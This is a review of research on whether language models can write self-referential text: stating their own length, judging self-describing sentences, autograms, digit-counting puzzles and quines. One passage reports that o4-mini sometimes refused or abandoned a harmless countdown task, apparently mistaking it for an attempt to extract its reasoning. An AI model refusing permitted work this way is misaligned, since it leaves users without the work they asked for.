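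Hou and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it wrote the same word repeatedly. When the model had to count silently, this activity changed steadily with the number of words written so far, which looks like a running tally. But the tally was imprecise, and Hou and colleagues infer that the model could not reliably compare it with the target and stop. When the model wrote out the count, the trend largely disappeared, perhaps because the model could read the last number and add one. The signal tracks words already written, so it isn't evidence that the model represents text it has yet to write.

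Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, reach a compatible conclusion about instructions in general. They conclude from how signals of success develop over a response that models monitor constraints as they write rather than planning for them beforehand. If this holds for word counts, a model that opens with "exactly 48 words" checks its text against that target as it writes, without having planned a 48-word text, and whether it succeeds depends on how well it checks.

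That check may work only up to a certain count. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked 126 language model versions to count a repeated letter in long, comma-separated rows. The models typically counted exactly up to some limit, then failed abruptly, often giving a round number such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made its first error at 27 items and soon settled on answers such as 60. Changing the letter or the separator often moved the limit.

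Dai and Fan found that reasoning versions of the same models used several times as many tokens and gained little. They conclude that extra computation can't restore a tally once the model has lost it. This conclusion applies to naming, the only one of the two tasks they tested. Hou and colleagues also found that models remained unreliable at naming when they counted openly. The conclusion may not apply to production, where the model can number each item as it writes.

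Another experiment by Dai and Fan is closer to essay writing. GPT-5.4-mini had to count a row of markers and answer a benchmark question in the same response. Questions that required reasoning or coding raised the counting error more than irrelevant code of the same length or a second counting task did. Writing sensible prose may interfere with counting in the same way, in which case a test that uses one repeated word would overestimate how well models count in ordinary writing.

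Xie and Lee report the worst counting results. They showed eleven models sentences of one to ten words, asked "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", and took the number of words as the correct answer. Accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words but averaged below 20% for ten. A model that took "token" in its technical sense could have given a reasonable answer and still been marked wrong. This plausibly explains at least some of the errors, since even Gemma 3 27B was exact up to 26 items in Dai and Fan's results.

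### What a written counter repairs

Xie and Lee's countdown prompt has models count as they write. The model writes a marker with the number of words left, then one word, then the next marker, and so on down to zero. A program removes the markers before measuring the text. GPT-4.1's large improvement was the biggest of several in free writing, as the table of exact matches shows.

| Model | Plain request | With countdown |
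|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

With the countdown, GPT-4.1's average error fell from 129 words to 2. The exception is o4-mini, for which the countdown produced more exact matches but raised the average error from 34 words to 347. It had done well without the countdown, presumably because it could count in its reasoning before it answered. With the countdown, it sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers, and Xie and Lee suspect that it wrongly treated the countdown as an attempt to make it reveal its reasoning.

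Some of the study's other figures are less reliable. The abstract reports that GPT-4.1 succeeded with the countdown on more than 95% of the varied questions mentioned above, but the results table gives 74.9%. Either figure is a large improvement on 9.7%. The countdown also works less well for long answers. On a benchmark with ten targets between 16 and 8,192 words or characters, GPT-4.1's exact matches rose from 4.5% to only 39.1%. Most of the remaining failures across models were one unit short because the model had run a marker and its word together, and a verifier for self-counting would reject all of these answers.

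GPT-4.1 had the same weights in both conditions, so an inability to produce a text of the right length can't have caused its failure on the plain request. It could end a passage on a given word once it knew where that word was, but it lacked an exact tally, which the markers supplied. However, the prompt with markers also contained detailed rules, a worked example and a list of typical mistakes, and it gave the model extra tokens for every word. A control with markers but no numbers would show how much of the gain came from the tally. Hou and colleagues' results support the same explanation, because their models also did far better at production with open counting and a much simpler instruction.

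A model might have a good idea of what it is about to write, including its approximate length, and still fail to state the exact length because it miscounts by two words. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about its continuation. Success with a countdown marker is equally weak evidence that it has such information, because the model can read how many words remain instead of estimating. When the marker reads 3, the model only has to end the sentence in three words.

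None of these studies combined the countdown with a number that the model chose and stated itself. Doing so would distinguish a failure to count from a failure of self-reference. The next table shows the results to expect if only one were the obstacle.

| Task | Only counting is hard | Only self-reference is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Given length, no counter | Low | High |
| Own stated length, no counter | Low | Low |
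| Given length, with counter | High | High |
| Own stated length, with counter | High | Low |

GPT-4.1's results in the first and third rows match the middle column. Vasileva's self-counting results come from different models and belong mostly in the second row, where both explanations predict failure. Only results for the fourth row would decide between the two explanations.

The experiment would be easy to run. A model could choose a number, write a draft with countdown markers in its reasoning, and copy the words without the markers, although QwQ-32B's errors show that copying can introduce mistakes. The markers could also stay in the answer, because under Vasileva's definition of a word, a marker joined to a word without a space doesn't add to the count. The model would then have to keep markers out of the phrase itself, which must appear intact, and attach the final zero to the last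 word.

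## Sentences that describe their own words

A sentence can also describe features of its wording other than length, such as which word comes last or whether it has a verb. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) was apparently the first test set for language models to focus on such sentences. In January 2024, nearly every model tested scored about as well as guessing, while people did far better. Those models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it reduces the problem to a very small case, in which the last few words of a sentence change the thing they describe.

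### Two endings for each sentence

Each example has a beginning and two possible endings with the same number of words. One ending is true of the finished sentence, while the other is true only of the beginning.

One example begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The second-to-last word so far is "sentence", so a writer who considers only the words already on the page would add "sentence". But adding a word makes "is" the second-to-last word, so the correct ending is "is", and the finished sentence reads "The penultimate word in this sentence is is."

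"The number of words in this sentence is" works the same way. It has eight words, so an ending of k words brings the total to 8 + k. A one-word number always makes the total nine, whichever number it is, so "nine" is the only one that makes the sentence true. "Eight" would count only the words before it. If longer endings are allowed, "exactly ten" also works.

| Beginning | True only of the beginning | True of the finished text |
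|---|---|---|
| The penultimate word in this sentence is | sentence | is |
| The number of words in this sentence is | eight | nine |
| This sentence | lacks a verb | has a verb |
| Is there an answer that follows this question? | No | Yes |
| If you added a word here: _ this sentence would be | eleven words | thirteen words |

In the last example, the beginning has ten words and the imagined word makes eleven, but the ending adds two more. Four experts in fields such as linguistics and computer science wrote 208 examples, 200 of them for the evaluation. Some of the other examples use computer code, emojis or words arranged on the page in the shape of a letter.

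The false endings can reveal one particular mistake. A model that always took "this sentence" to mean the text so far would choose the false ending every time and score 0%. A score near 50% suggests a different problem, such as being unable to work out the property at all.

Nothing comes after the ending, so the model doesn't have to forecast later text or write to fit an earlier claim. It can use the report method, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of look-ahead. The sentences also refer to their own text and not to the model that completes them, and these are separate kinds of self-reference.

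### How the scoring works

Thrush and colleagues call the first measure generation. The model receives only the beginning, without instructions, and they compare the loss it assigns to each ending. Loss is lower for text that the model finds more likely. The score for one example is

g = 1 if L(true ending | beginning) < L(false ending | beginning), and 0 otherwise.

For verification, the model judges whether a finished sentence is true or false. Each example has one true and one false sentence, and each correct judgement earns half a point, so a model that always answers "True" scores 50%.

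A relative version of this score corrects for such a bias by giving the model a full point if it leans more strongly towards "True" for the true sentence than for the false one. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 80% for the true sentence and 70% for the false one. It would judge both sentences true, earning half a point on the ordinary score but a full point on the relative score.

The relative score also helps with ambiguous sentences. The dataset labels "Why doesn't this question have an answer? It does, though." as true, but GPT-4 called it false, which is defensible because the question assumes something false. It is easier to agree that this version is closer to the truth than one ending in "It just doesn't."

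In the last form of verification, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. A program then searches the response for the words "true" and "false", and gives no credit if it finds both or neither.

### The scores from January 2024

The table shows four of the 14 models, with scores in per cent. "Examples" means that the prompt included a few solved items.

| | Generation | Verification | Verification with examples | Relative | Relative with examples | Written reasoning |
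|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 57.0 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, chat model | 53.5 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 53.0 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 | – | 59.3 | 60.3 | 64.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| People | – | – | 89.3 | – | 93.0 | – |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On generation, the part of the study closest to writing a sentence, the 11 open models scored between 52.5% and 57%, with a margin of error of about seven points, so none was clearly better than guessing. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored between 59% and 66% on verification and was the only model to beat chance on every measure it was tested on. It has no generation score because OpenAI's interface didn't return enough probabilities to calculate the loss of a whole ending.

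The very low scores for written reasoning are mostly due to output format, since many open models never gave a verdict. GPT-4 nearly always gave one, but sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. One sentence states that the digit "1" appears in it "exactly 1 plus one times", which is true because the digit appears twice. GPT-4 counted the digit once and the word "one" once, and concluded that the sentence was true.

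The comparison somewhat favoured the human participants. They were crowd workers who had passed a test of five similar items and could search online. Up to ten of them judged each sentence, and Thrush and colleagues pooled their judgements. The dataset also leaves out ten examples that one expert had written and another couldn't understand without an explanation. An average person working alone would probably have scored less than 89%, but these details probably don't explain the whole gap of 27 to 29 points. People did not take the generation test.

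An expert also sorted the examples into ten overlapping categories. The next table gives the average for the two easiest and four hardest categories, across all models and all probability-based scores.

| Category | Number of examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a question | 22 | 62.6% |
| Whether an element is present | 31 | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic and counting | 62 | 51.8% |
| Letters, syllables and other parts of words | 48 | 51.5% |
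| Hypothetical changes to the sentence | 24 | 48.6% |
| Location of an element | 55 | 47.7% |

General knowledge may be enough to answer some of the easier items. Nearly all sentences have verbs, so a model could prefer "This sentence has a verb" without examining the sentence. It can't find a word's position or the number of words this way. GPT-4 scored 53% to 56% on arithmetic and counting, but 64% to 84% on the 25 examples that involve grammatical terms. Poor counting could therefore look like trouble with self-reference, as it could with answers that state their own length.

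The average score of open models rose at each step across four sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. If size had no effect, the four averages would fall in that order one time in 24, so this is modest evidence of a trend.

### The control without self-reference

Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 of the examples to test whether self-reference was the hard part. They replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" and added the original after the rewritten sentence. One control item is "The number of words in the following sentence is nine" followed by the original, "The number of words in this sentence is nine." The model has to judge the first sentence, which is about the second, so it still has to count words but no longer has to interpret a sentence that refers to itself.

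Most models did about equally well on the self-referential version and the control. They should have done much better on the control if self-reference were the main difficulty. On generation, no open model did better on the control, and the open models averaged almost four points lower on it, although each difference was within its margin of error. Differences on the written-reasoning measure were sometimes above 25 points, but they mean little for models that often failed to give a verdict.

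These results don't show that self-reference is easy. A model that can't count the words in any sentence will fail both versions, and its scores can't reveal whether self-reference would have caused further trouble. Suppose a model can work out the relevant property in a share m of the examples, can also handle the self-reference in a share s of those, and guesses in all other cases. Its expected scores are

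control = 1/2 + m/2,

original = 1/2 + ms/2,

and the difference is m(1 − s)/2. If the model scores 55% on the control, m is 0.1. Even if it can't handle self-reference at all, so that s = 0, it loses only five points on the original. If it always chose the wrong ending in those cases instead of guessing, it would lose ten. The margin of error on the generation differences was also about ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed a complete inability to handle self-reference. A model that scored 95% on the control could lose 45 points by guessing, which would be impossible to miss.

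GPT-4 was given a sentence that doubles its words ("Out out of of all all") and claims that all of them are repeated. It overlooked the last two words, "are repeated", which appear only once. It made the same mistake on the control version, so there was no sign that self-reference caused it.

GPT-4 was also the only model that scored high enough for the control to be informative. It did better on the control by every measure, but the margins varied widely.

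| Measure | GPT-4's gain on the control, in points |
|---|---|
| Verification | 12.1 ± 6.8 |
| Verification with examples | 3.7 ± 6.8 |
| Relative | 10.5 ± 10.5 |
| Relative with examples | 6.3 ± 10.5 |
| Written reasoning | 1.1 ± 7.4 |

The 12-point gain is nearly twice its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the largest of 63 comparisons that use probabilities. But the gain was much smaller when the prompt included solved examples, and almost zero when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. The two versions also used different prompts, one about "a self-referential statement" and the other about "a statement about a sentence", and GPT-4 may have reacted to the unfamiliar label. Thrush and colleagues say there is limited evidence that self-reference was harder for GPT-4, which seems right.

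The control has its own weakness, because each item contains two nearly identical sentences. In the word-count example, the first sentence has ten words and the second has nine. A model that counted the words in the wrong sentence would reject a true statement, which could hide some of the benefit of removing the self-reference.

### Choosing an ending and writing one

The generation score compares the probabilities a model gives to two endings that the experimenters wrote, without having the model generate anything. The model may be unlikely to write either ending. Suppose that after "The number of words in this sentence is" a model gives "nine" a probability of 2% and "eight" 1%. It earns a full point, but it would write "nine" only about once in 50 attempts. Another model that gives "nine" 1%, "eight" 2% and "exactly ten" 20% would score zero, even though it is much more likely to finish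 the sentence truthfully.

Supplying the endings also removes the search for a solution. This matters little when the answer is "nine", but a great deal in tasks such as autograms, where a correct sentence is easy to check but hard to find. Offering two endings also raises the chance of a correct random guess from almost zero to one half.

The score can also depend on habits of wording. "The penultimate word in this sentence is is" looks like a typing error, so a model might prefer a false ending just for that reason. A tester could check for such habits by adding a word to a prompt. With "long" added, "The number of words in this long sentence is" should end with "ten" instead of "nine". A model that preferred "nine" both with and without "long" would not be counting. The generation test also includes no instruction to tell the truth, and a model trained to predict text may reasonably expect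 some sentences to be false.

Verification requires the model to judge whether a sentence is true, but the sentence is already finished, so the model doesn't have to anticipate the effect of its own next word. It also has to turn what it knows into a verdict, which may add difficulty. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that models are poor at reporting their own knowledge of language. So a model could favour true endings and still misjudge the finished sentences.

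A more direct test would let the model finish the sentence and then check whether the result is true. The checker would have to accept unexpected answers. For example, "The number of words in this sentence is odd" is true, and so is "The penultimate word in this sentence is not sentence", because its second-to-last word is "not". A tester could avoid most such answers by asking for a number or a single word.

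### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the dataset on newer models. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026), an overview of research on language about language, lists understanding self-referential sentences as a research question and cites only the 2024 study. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen et al., 2026) also relies on that study when it describes models as performing at or near chance. That was a fair summary of most models in January 2024, but it is a poor guide to current models' abilities.

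A rerun should still be possible, because Thrush and colleagues encrypted the examples they released, and included a script to decrypt them, to keep them out of training data that companies collect automatically from the web. The examples printed in the paper, including the two about the penultimate word and the number of words, are not encrypted, so a newer model might answer those from memory.

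The closest later experiment is about truth instead of wording. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models sets of statements that referred to one another and asked whether a particular statement was true, false, undetermined or part of an inconsistent set. In the main test, the statements formed a loop with exactly one solution. Suppose A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. There is no obvious place to start because each statement depends on another, but trying all eight combinations shows that A and B must be true and C false. As with some solutions to Robinson's digit puzzle, working step by step may not reach this fixed point.

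Bae also made versions that replaced some of the references with fixed values, which broke the loop without changing the solution. The models answered 72% of these correctly and 32% of the loops, and they wrongly called the loops inconsistent 31 percentage points more often. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these false verdicts, because when Bae restated the loops as logical constraints that didn't mention truth, the models got only 18% right but called far fewer of them inconsistent.

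A smaller set of 64 ordinary-language items is more relevant to self-reference. It includes sentences that refer to themselves but whose truth a reader can settle in a few steps. An example might be "This sentence is true or two plus two is four", which is true because two plus two is four. The models wrongly called such sentences inconsistent 23 points less often than self-referential sentences that have a definite answer but can't be settled this way. Qwen3-VL-8B answered all the easily settled sentences correctly.

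Bae acknowledges a flaw in that comparison. Half of the sentences that can't be settled step by step have the form "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false". The correct answer is "false", but the content is a contradiction, so a model might understandably answer "inconsistent". The gap was 37.5 points for items whose answer is "false" but only 9.4 points for those whose answer is "true", and a single model accounted for all of the 9.4-point gap.

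Anyone can check "The number of words in this sentence is nine" by counting. Qwen's perfect score on sentences with a definite truth value suggests that this kind of self-reference need not be an obstacle once a model has the other skills a task requires. However, Bae's models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning, and were labeling finished text, so they did not have to choose a word that would change the sentence they were describing.

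## Autograms: sentences that count their own letters

In an autogram, the letters in the number words are counted too, and all the counts have to be right at the same time. Scientific American published a well-known example in 1984, which Lee Sallows had built a machine to find. It begins "This pangram contains four as, one b, two cs, one d, thirty es" and continues through the alphabet to z. (A pangram is a text that uses every letter.) Nobody appears to have tested language models on autograms systematically, so their value as a test of look-ahead has to be judged mostly from how the task works.

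### One equation for each letter

Let n_ℓ be the count that the sentence gives for the letter ℓ. The sentence is true when every letter satisfies

n_ℓ = c_ℓ + Σ_m w_ℓ(n_m).

Here c_ℓ is the number of times ℓ occurs in the fixed wording, including the letters that label the entries, and w_ℓ(n) is the number of times ℓ occurs in the written form of the number n. The sum runs over every letter m in the list. The written form of any number above one includes a plural s, since the sentence has "one b" but "two cs".

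The English names of the numbers from one to ninety-nine use only sixteen letters: e, f, g, h, i, l, n, o, r, s, t, u, v, w, x and y. The other ten letters appear only in the fixed wording, so the writer can count them directly. In the 1984 sentence, the letter a appears four times, twice in "pangram", once in "contains" and once as the label for its own entry. Once the writer has filled in those ten counts, their number names become part of the fixed text, which leaves sixteen equations with sixteen unknowns.

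Some of these equations are simple. The letter y, for example, appears only in the names of numbers from twenty up, so its count is the number of entries of twenty or more plus any y's in the fixed wording. The table shows how six of the linked counts in the 1984 sentence arise.

| Letter | In the fixed wording | In the number names | Stated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 2 | 3 (eight, and eighteen twice) | 5 |
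| l | 1 | 1 (eleven) | 2 |
| u | 1 | 1 (four) | 2 |
| w | 1 | 7 (twenty-seven, and two six times) | 8 |
| x | 1 | 1 (six) | 2 |
| y | 1 | 2 (thirty and twenty-seven) | 3 |

The count of e's is much harder to get right, because 80 of the 99 number names contain an e. Almost any correction elsewhere in the list can change that count.

### Robinson's digit sentence

Robinson's puzzle, in which a sentence states how often each digit from 0 to 9 occurs in it, is small enough to solve by hand. Each digit occurs once as a label, so

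n_d = 1 + the number of times d occurs in the ten blanks.

The table follows repeated substitution from a 1 in every blank.

| | Count of 0s | Count of 1s | Count of 2s | Counts of 3s to 9s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Round 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 each |
| Round 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 each |
| Round 3 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 1 each |

The first sentence has eleven 1s, ten in the blanks and one as a label. Replacing a 1 with 11 adds another, which makes twelve. Writing 12 instead brings the count back to eleven and adds a 2. Entering these new counts makes the sentence true, and another round changes nothing.

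The other solution, in order from 0 to 9, is 1, 7, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. Robinson proved that there are only two, and Math Central, a mathematics site at the University of Regina, explains why. The argument is short when one entry has two digits. The sentence then has 21 digits, so the ten counts must add up to 21. The two-digit entry has to be the count of 1s, and it can't exceed 12, because each of the other nine counts is at least 1. If it were 12, every other count would be 1, but the 2 in "12" means there are at least two 2s. If it were 10, the 0 in "10" would bring the count of 0s to 2. The sentence would then need at least three 2s, and the total would exceed 21. The entry must therefore be 11, and the other nine counts add up to 10. Exactly one of them is a 2, and it can only be the count of 2s.

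Math Central also notes that the puzzle is ambiguous. If a reader counts whole numbers instead of digits, ten 1s and one of everything else is a correct answer, because the 1 in "10" no longer counts as a 1.

From many other starting points, substitution ends up alternating between these two sets of counts:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
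| First set | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second set | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first set contains a 7 and a 4, so the writer records two 7s and two 4s. But the same round replaces that 7 with an 8 and that 4 with a 2, which makes the new counts wrong. Each set of counts is correct for the other sentence but wrong for its own. Puzzle writers have published pairs of sentences deliberately written to count each other's letters.

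There are ten billion ways to fill the blanks with single digits. Substitution leads from about 72% of them to the cycle and from about 28% to the solution with seven 1s. Fewer than 0.04% lead to the solution with eleven 1s, although these include the obvious starting point, a 1 in every blank.

Correcting one entry at a time can break the cycle. Starting from the first set, the writer corrects the count of 0s, recounts the changed sentence, then corrects the count of 1s, and so on up to 9. Three such passes reach the solution with seven 1s. Each correction takes account of the previous ones, but the method isn't guaranteed to work for other sentences.

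### How people found autograms

Sallows, a British electronics engineer working in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, composed his first autogram in 1982. The writer Rudy Kousbroek then published a Dutch pangram that counted its own letters and challenged Sallows to produce an English version. Translating the Dutch sentence would not work, because English number names contain different letters and so give different equations. Sallows built an electronic device, the Pangram Machine, that stepped through combinations of counts and tested each one. It eventually found the 1984 sentence.

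Even with only ten plausible values for each of the sixteen linked counts, there would be 10¹⁶ combinations, and a machine that tested a million per second would need more than 300 years to test them all. A practical search therefore has to narrow the possibilities. The simple equations help because a program can calculate the number of y's from the other counts instead of trying every value.

The programmer tuzz's *Pangram Machine* implements in software the algorithm behind Sallows's second machine, the Mark II. Given a new opening, such as "This autogram contains", it completes the narrowed search in about 13.5 seconds on one core of an Apple M1 chip. If it finds nothing, an autogram may still exist outside the part searched.

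A solver can also start with arbitrary counts and correct them letter by letter until nothing changes, which Hofstadter called "Robinsonizing", after Robinson. Sallows's work appeared in Scientific American with a challenge to find an autogram beginning "This computer-generated pangram contains". According to djm.cc, the computer scientist Larry Tesler solved it very quickly using this method, although others credit J. R. Letaw with the same sentence.

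A programmer can solve an autogram without devising a search. Erkok stated the conditions of Robinson's sentence in SBV, a Haskell programming library that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, and it found both solutions. A language model that can run code could do the same.

### Writing the counts from left to right

A model that writes an autogram without a draft can get the first four entries right fairly easily, because the counts of a, b, c and d depend only on the fixed wording, which the prompt may supply. To write "thirty" for e, however, the model needs to know how many e's will occur in the names of counts it hasn't yet written, and those counts depend on one another and on the entry for e. In practice, it would need to have solved most of the equations already.

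A model might guess the number of e's correctly, since several published autograms have around thirty. But even if it had an independent 50% chance of getting each of the sixteen linked entries right, it would get them all right only once in 65,536 attempts on average.

Committing to a number early helps little here, though it makes a self-chosen word count manageable. After writing "thirty" as the number of e's, the model would have to make the rest of the list bring the total to thirty while keeping every other entry true. It could adjust the totals slightly with the closing words, for instance by writing "and" instead of "&" before the last entry. But "and" adds an a, an n and a d, and the entries for those letters have already been written by then.

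The last entries become easier again. When the model reaches y, nearly every other number is already written, and it can count those from twenty up. This is the report method, which requires no look-ahead. A model that can't look ahead could therefore do well at both ends of the alphabet and badly in the middle.

Partial credit would be misleading for the same reason. A model that considered only the fixed wording could get ten of 26 entries right, or 38%. A tester would learn more from the entry for e, if the model hadn't seen the answer before.

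### What tests of models exist

Vasileva's benchmark requires a correct word count, not an inventory of letters. The nearest thing to a systematic test of autograms is a single problem in *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark in which models construct mathematical objects with given properties. For this problem, models must produce number sequences that describe themselves. The first entry gives the number of 0s in the sequence, the second gives the number of 1s, and so on. For example, 1, 2, 1, 0 contains one 0, two 1s, one 2 and no 3s.

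Google's Flash Thinking failed all four variations of the problem. In its reasoning, it tried to search through every case and made mistakes. OpenAI's o1 solved three. It recognised the connection with self-describing numbers, which are well known in recreational mathematics, and recalled the examples. It failed the variation with n = 17, although the same construction works there. *MathConstruct* suggests that this may be because typical examples on the internet contain only single digits.

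That is a plausible case of recall failing just beyond the familiar examples, but it is only one problem, and both models were current in early 2025. Both could also reason before answering, so even o1's successes don't show whether a model can choose the first number by anticipating the others.

The other evidence is anecdotal. In one informal trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to say how many times the letter "a" appeared in its own response. It answered four, started to recount, remarked that the answer changed as it wrote, and settled on roughly 15 to 20. The remark fairly describes the problem, but a single reply is almost no evidence of how often a model would succeed.

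Models have also had trouble counting letters in text that someone else wrote, which they would need to do reliably to check an autogram. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* describes a trial from December 2024 in which ChatGPT counted the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. It answered 56, although its own word-by-word counts added up to 55 and the correct total was 50. When asked again, it got the total right.

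Autograms are difficult for language models partly because the models receive text as tokens, which usually contain several letters. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* cites 2024 work that raised letter-counting accuracy from under 10% to between 90% and 98% by splitting text into single characters and having models reason step by step. That may still be too low for an autogram. A model with an independent 95% chance of counting each letter correctly would get all sixteen linked counts right only 44% of the time, and a search by repeated correction requires many such counts. Newer models may well be more accurate.

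### What success or failure would mean

If the prompt allows a known autogram, a model's correct answer is likely to be a copy. Many autograms are on the web, and some versions of the task have very few answers. One example is the reflexicon, a list of letter counts with no opening words. After an extensive computer search, Sallows conjectured that English has only three, not counting those padded with unnecessary entries. All three are public, so a model that produced one without reasoning or code probably memorized it.

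Changing the opening makes copying easier to detect. If the 1984 sentence began "This pangram lists" instead of "This pangram contains", it would have three a's instead of four and one c instead of two. A model that recited the published counts would then get the first entry wrong. The tester would first have to search for a solution, because the new opening might not have one.

A model that can run code can produce an autogram, even from a new opening, without representing any of the answer before the program prints it. This should be fairly easy for current models because the algorithm is public and runs in seconds. Success with visible reasoning but no code would show that a model can count and revise accurately over a long stretch of work. In both cases the model only has to copy a finished list into its answer.

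Success without code or reasoning would be much more informative. If a model repeatedly gave the right number of e's for new openings, the result would be hard to explain without some internal representation of the later counts. But nearly all models would probably fail such a test, and their failure would be weak evidence that they can't plan ahead. They might be unable to count letters or, like people, unable to solve sixteen linked equations without writing out the steps. Sallows could plan a sentence before writing it, but he still needed a machine to solve equations like these.

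Variants of Robinson's sentence would make a more practical test, because they avoid spelling and have fewer plausible answers. For example, changing the opening from "In this sentence" to "In sentence 5" adds a 5, which makes both of Robinson's solutions wrong. There are again exactly two correct answers: 1, 6, 4, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 6, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. Substitution starting from all ones now takes nine rounds, instead of three, to reach the first of these. A model that answers without reasoning can still guess the count of 0s, which is 1 in both answers, but the count of 1s comes next and depends on nearly everything after it.

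## Quines: outputs that reproduce themselves

Quines are a poor test of look-ahead because programmers have a recipe for them that requires no search. A model that has learned the recipe and copies accurately can write a quine without predicting any of its later output. Writing a quine is therefore much easier in practice than getting 26 letter counts right, even though the quine has to match its own output down to the last character, which seems like a stricter demand.

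### A template used twice

*Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out that a quine can't contain its own text as a quotation. A program of the form `print("...")` prints only the text between the quotation marks. The program also includes the word `print`, the brackets and the quotation marks themselves, so it is always longer than what it prints.

It can contain a template of itself, with a gap where the template belongs, and an instruction that prints the template with a copy of itself in the gap. *Quine Programs*, a web page with examples in 13 languages, gives this version in Python:

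```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The statement before the middle semicolon stores the 16-character template inside the quotation marks as `s`. The second statement prints the result of `s%s`. When a percent sign stands between a string and a value, Python inserts the value into the string. The code `%r` marks where the value goes and puts quotation marks around it, while `%%` produces one percent sign. Here the template is also the value, so Python fills it in as follows.

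| Piece of the template | What Python prints | Characters printed |
|---|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` | 2 |
| `%r` | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` | 18 |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` | 8 |
| `%%` | `%` | 1 |
| `s)` | `s)` | 2 |

The printed pieces join to form the 31 characters of the program. Python's `print` also adds a line break, so the file has to end with one. The same web page offers a version for files without a final line break, but that version sets the wrong option and prints the line break anyway. A verifier that compares every character would reject it.

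In `s%s`, Python interprets the string on the left and only copies the one on the right. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares this with the self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann began designing in the late 1940s. One part of his machine builds a new machine from a blueprint, another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller attaches the copy to the new machine.

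### What Kleene's theorem guarantees

Python's formatting codes make the quine short, but quines don't depend on them. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that, for any computable rule f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves identically to f(e). Let f(x) be a program that prints the text x. Then f(e) prints e, and since e behaves the same way, it prints its own text.

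The proof shows how to build the program. Let d(t) be the program produced by inserting a template t into its own gap. Let m be a template that, when its gap is filled with a text t, becomes a program that does whatever f(d(t)) does. Inserting m into its own gap gives the program e = d(m). By the definition of m, e does the same thing as f(d(m)), which is f(e). In the Python example, m is the 16-character template and `s%s` computes d(s).

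Every Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, has a quine as long as its programs can print any text. *Programs as Diagrams* describes a single construction that works in all these languages. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss proves the recursion theorem with explicit programs for a simple machine that has no quotation device.

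The theorem also yields programs that print facts about themselves. This one prints 41, which is its length in characters:

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

Writing a program that prints its own letter counts is routine, unlike writing an autogram. The programmer doesn't need to know the counts, because Python rebuilds the program's text and counts the letters.

Programmers exclude some solutions as cheating. *Quine Programs* rules out printing the contents of the program's own file and using a language feature that lets a program inspect its own code. *Quines*, a page at Stanford, also excludes the empty program, which prints nothing and so reproduces itself. An empty program won a prize in the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose rules have since banned such entries. Some languages have a command that prints the program's own source code. In the joke language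 HQ9+, for example, the one-letter program `Q` prints itself.

### What writing a quine requires

A model can write the Python quine from left to right without looking ahead, as long as it then follows the template it has written. It writes `print(s%%s)` inside the quotation marks before it writes `print(s%s)` outside them. By then the template determines the remaining characters, so the model can copy them, changing only `%%` to `%`.

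The order can also be reversed:

```
p=lambda s:print(s%s);p('p=lambda s:print(s%%s);p(%r)')
```

Here the working code comes before the template, so a model can use the report method. In either order, one half of the program is nearly a copy of the other.

A tester could check for copying by changing the template partway through, much as in the forced-number test. For example, the tester could add `;x=5` to the end of the template and let the model continue. A model that works from the template will also add `;x=5` to the end of the program, producing a correct quine, while a model that recites a memorised program will leave it out and fail.

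The output also comes from the interpreter rather than the model. The model has to know what Python will do with the code, which is an ordinary programming skill. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, but they say this doesn't establish introspection in any particular language model.

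### GPT-4's quine and the dispute over memorisation

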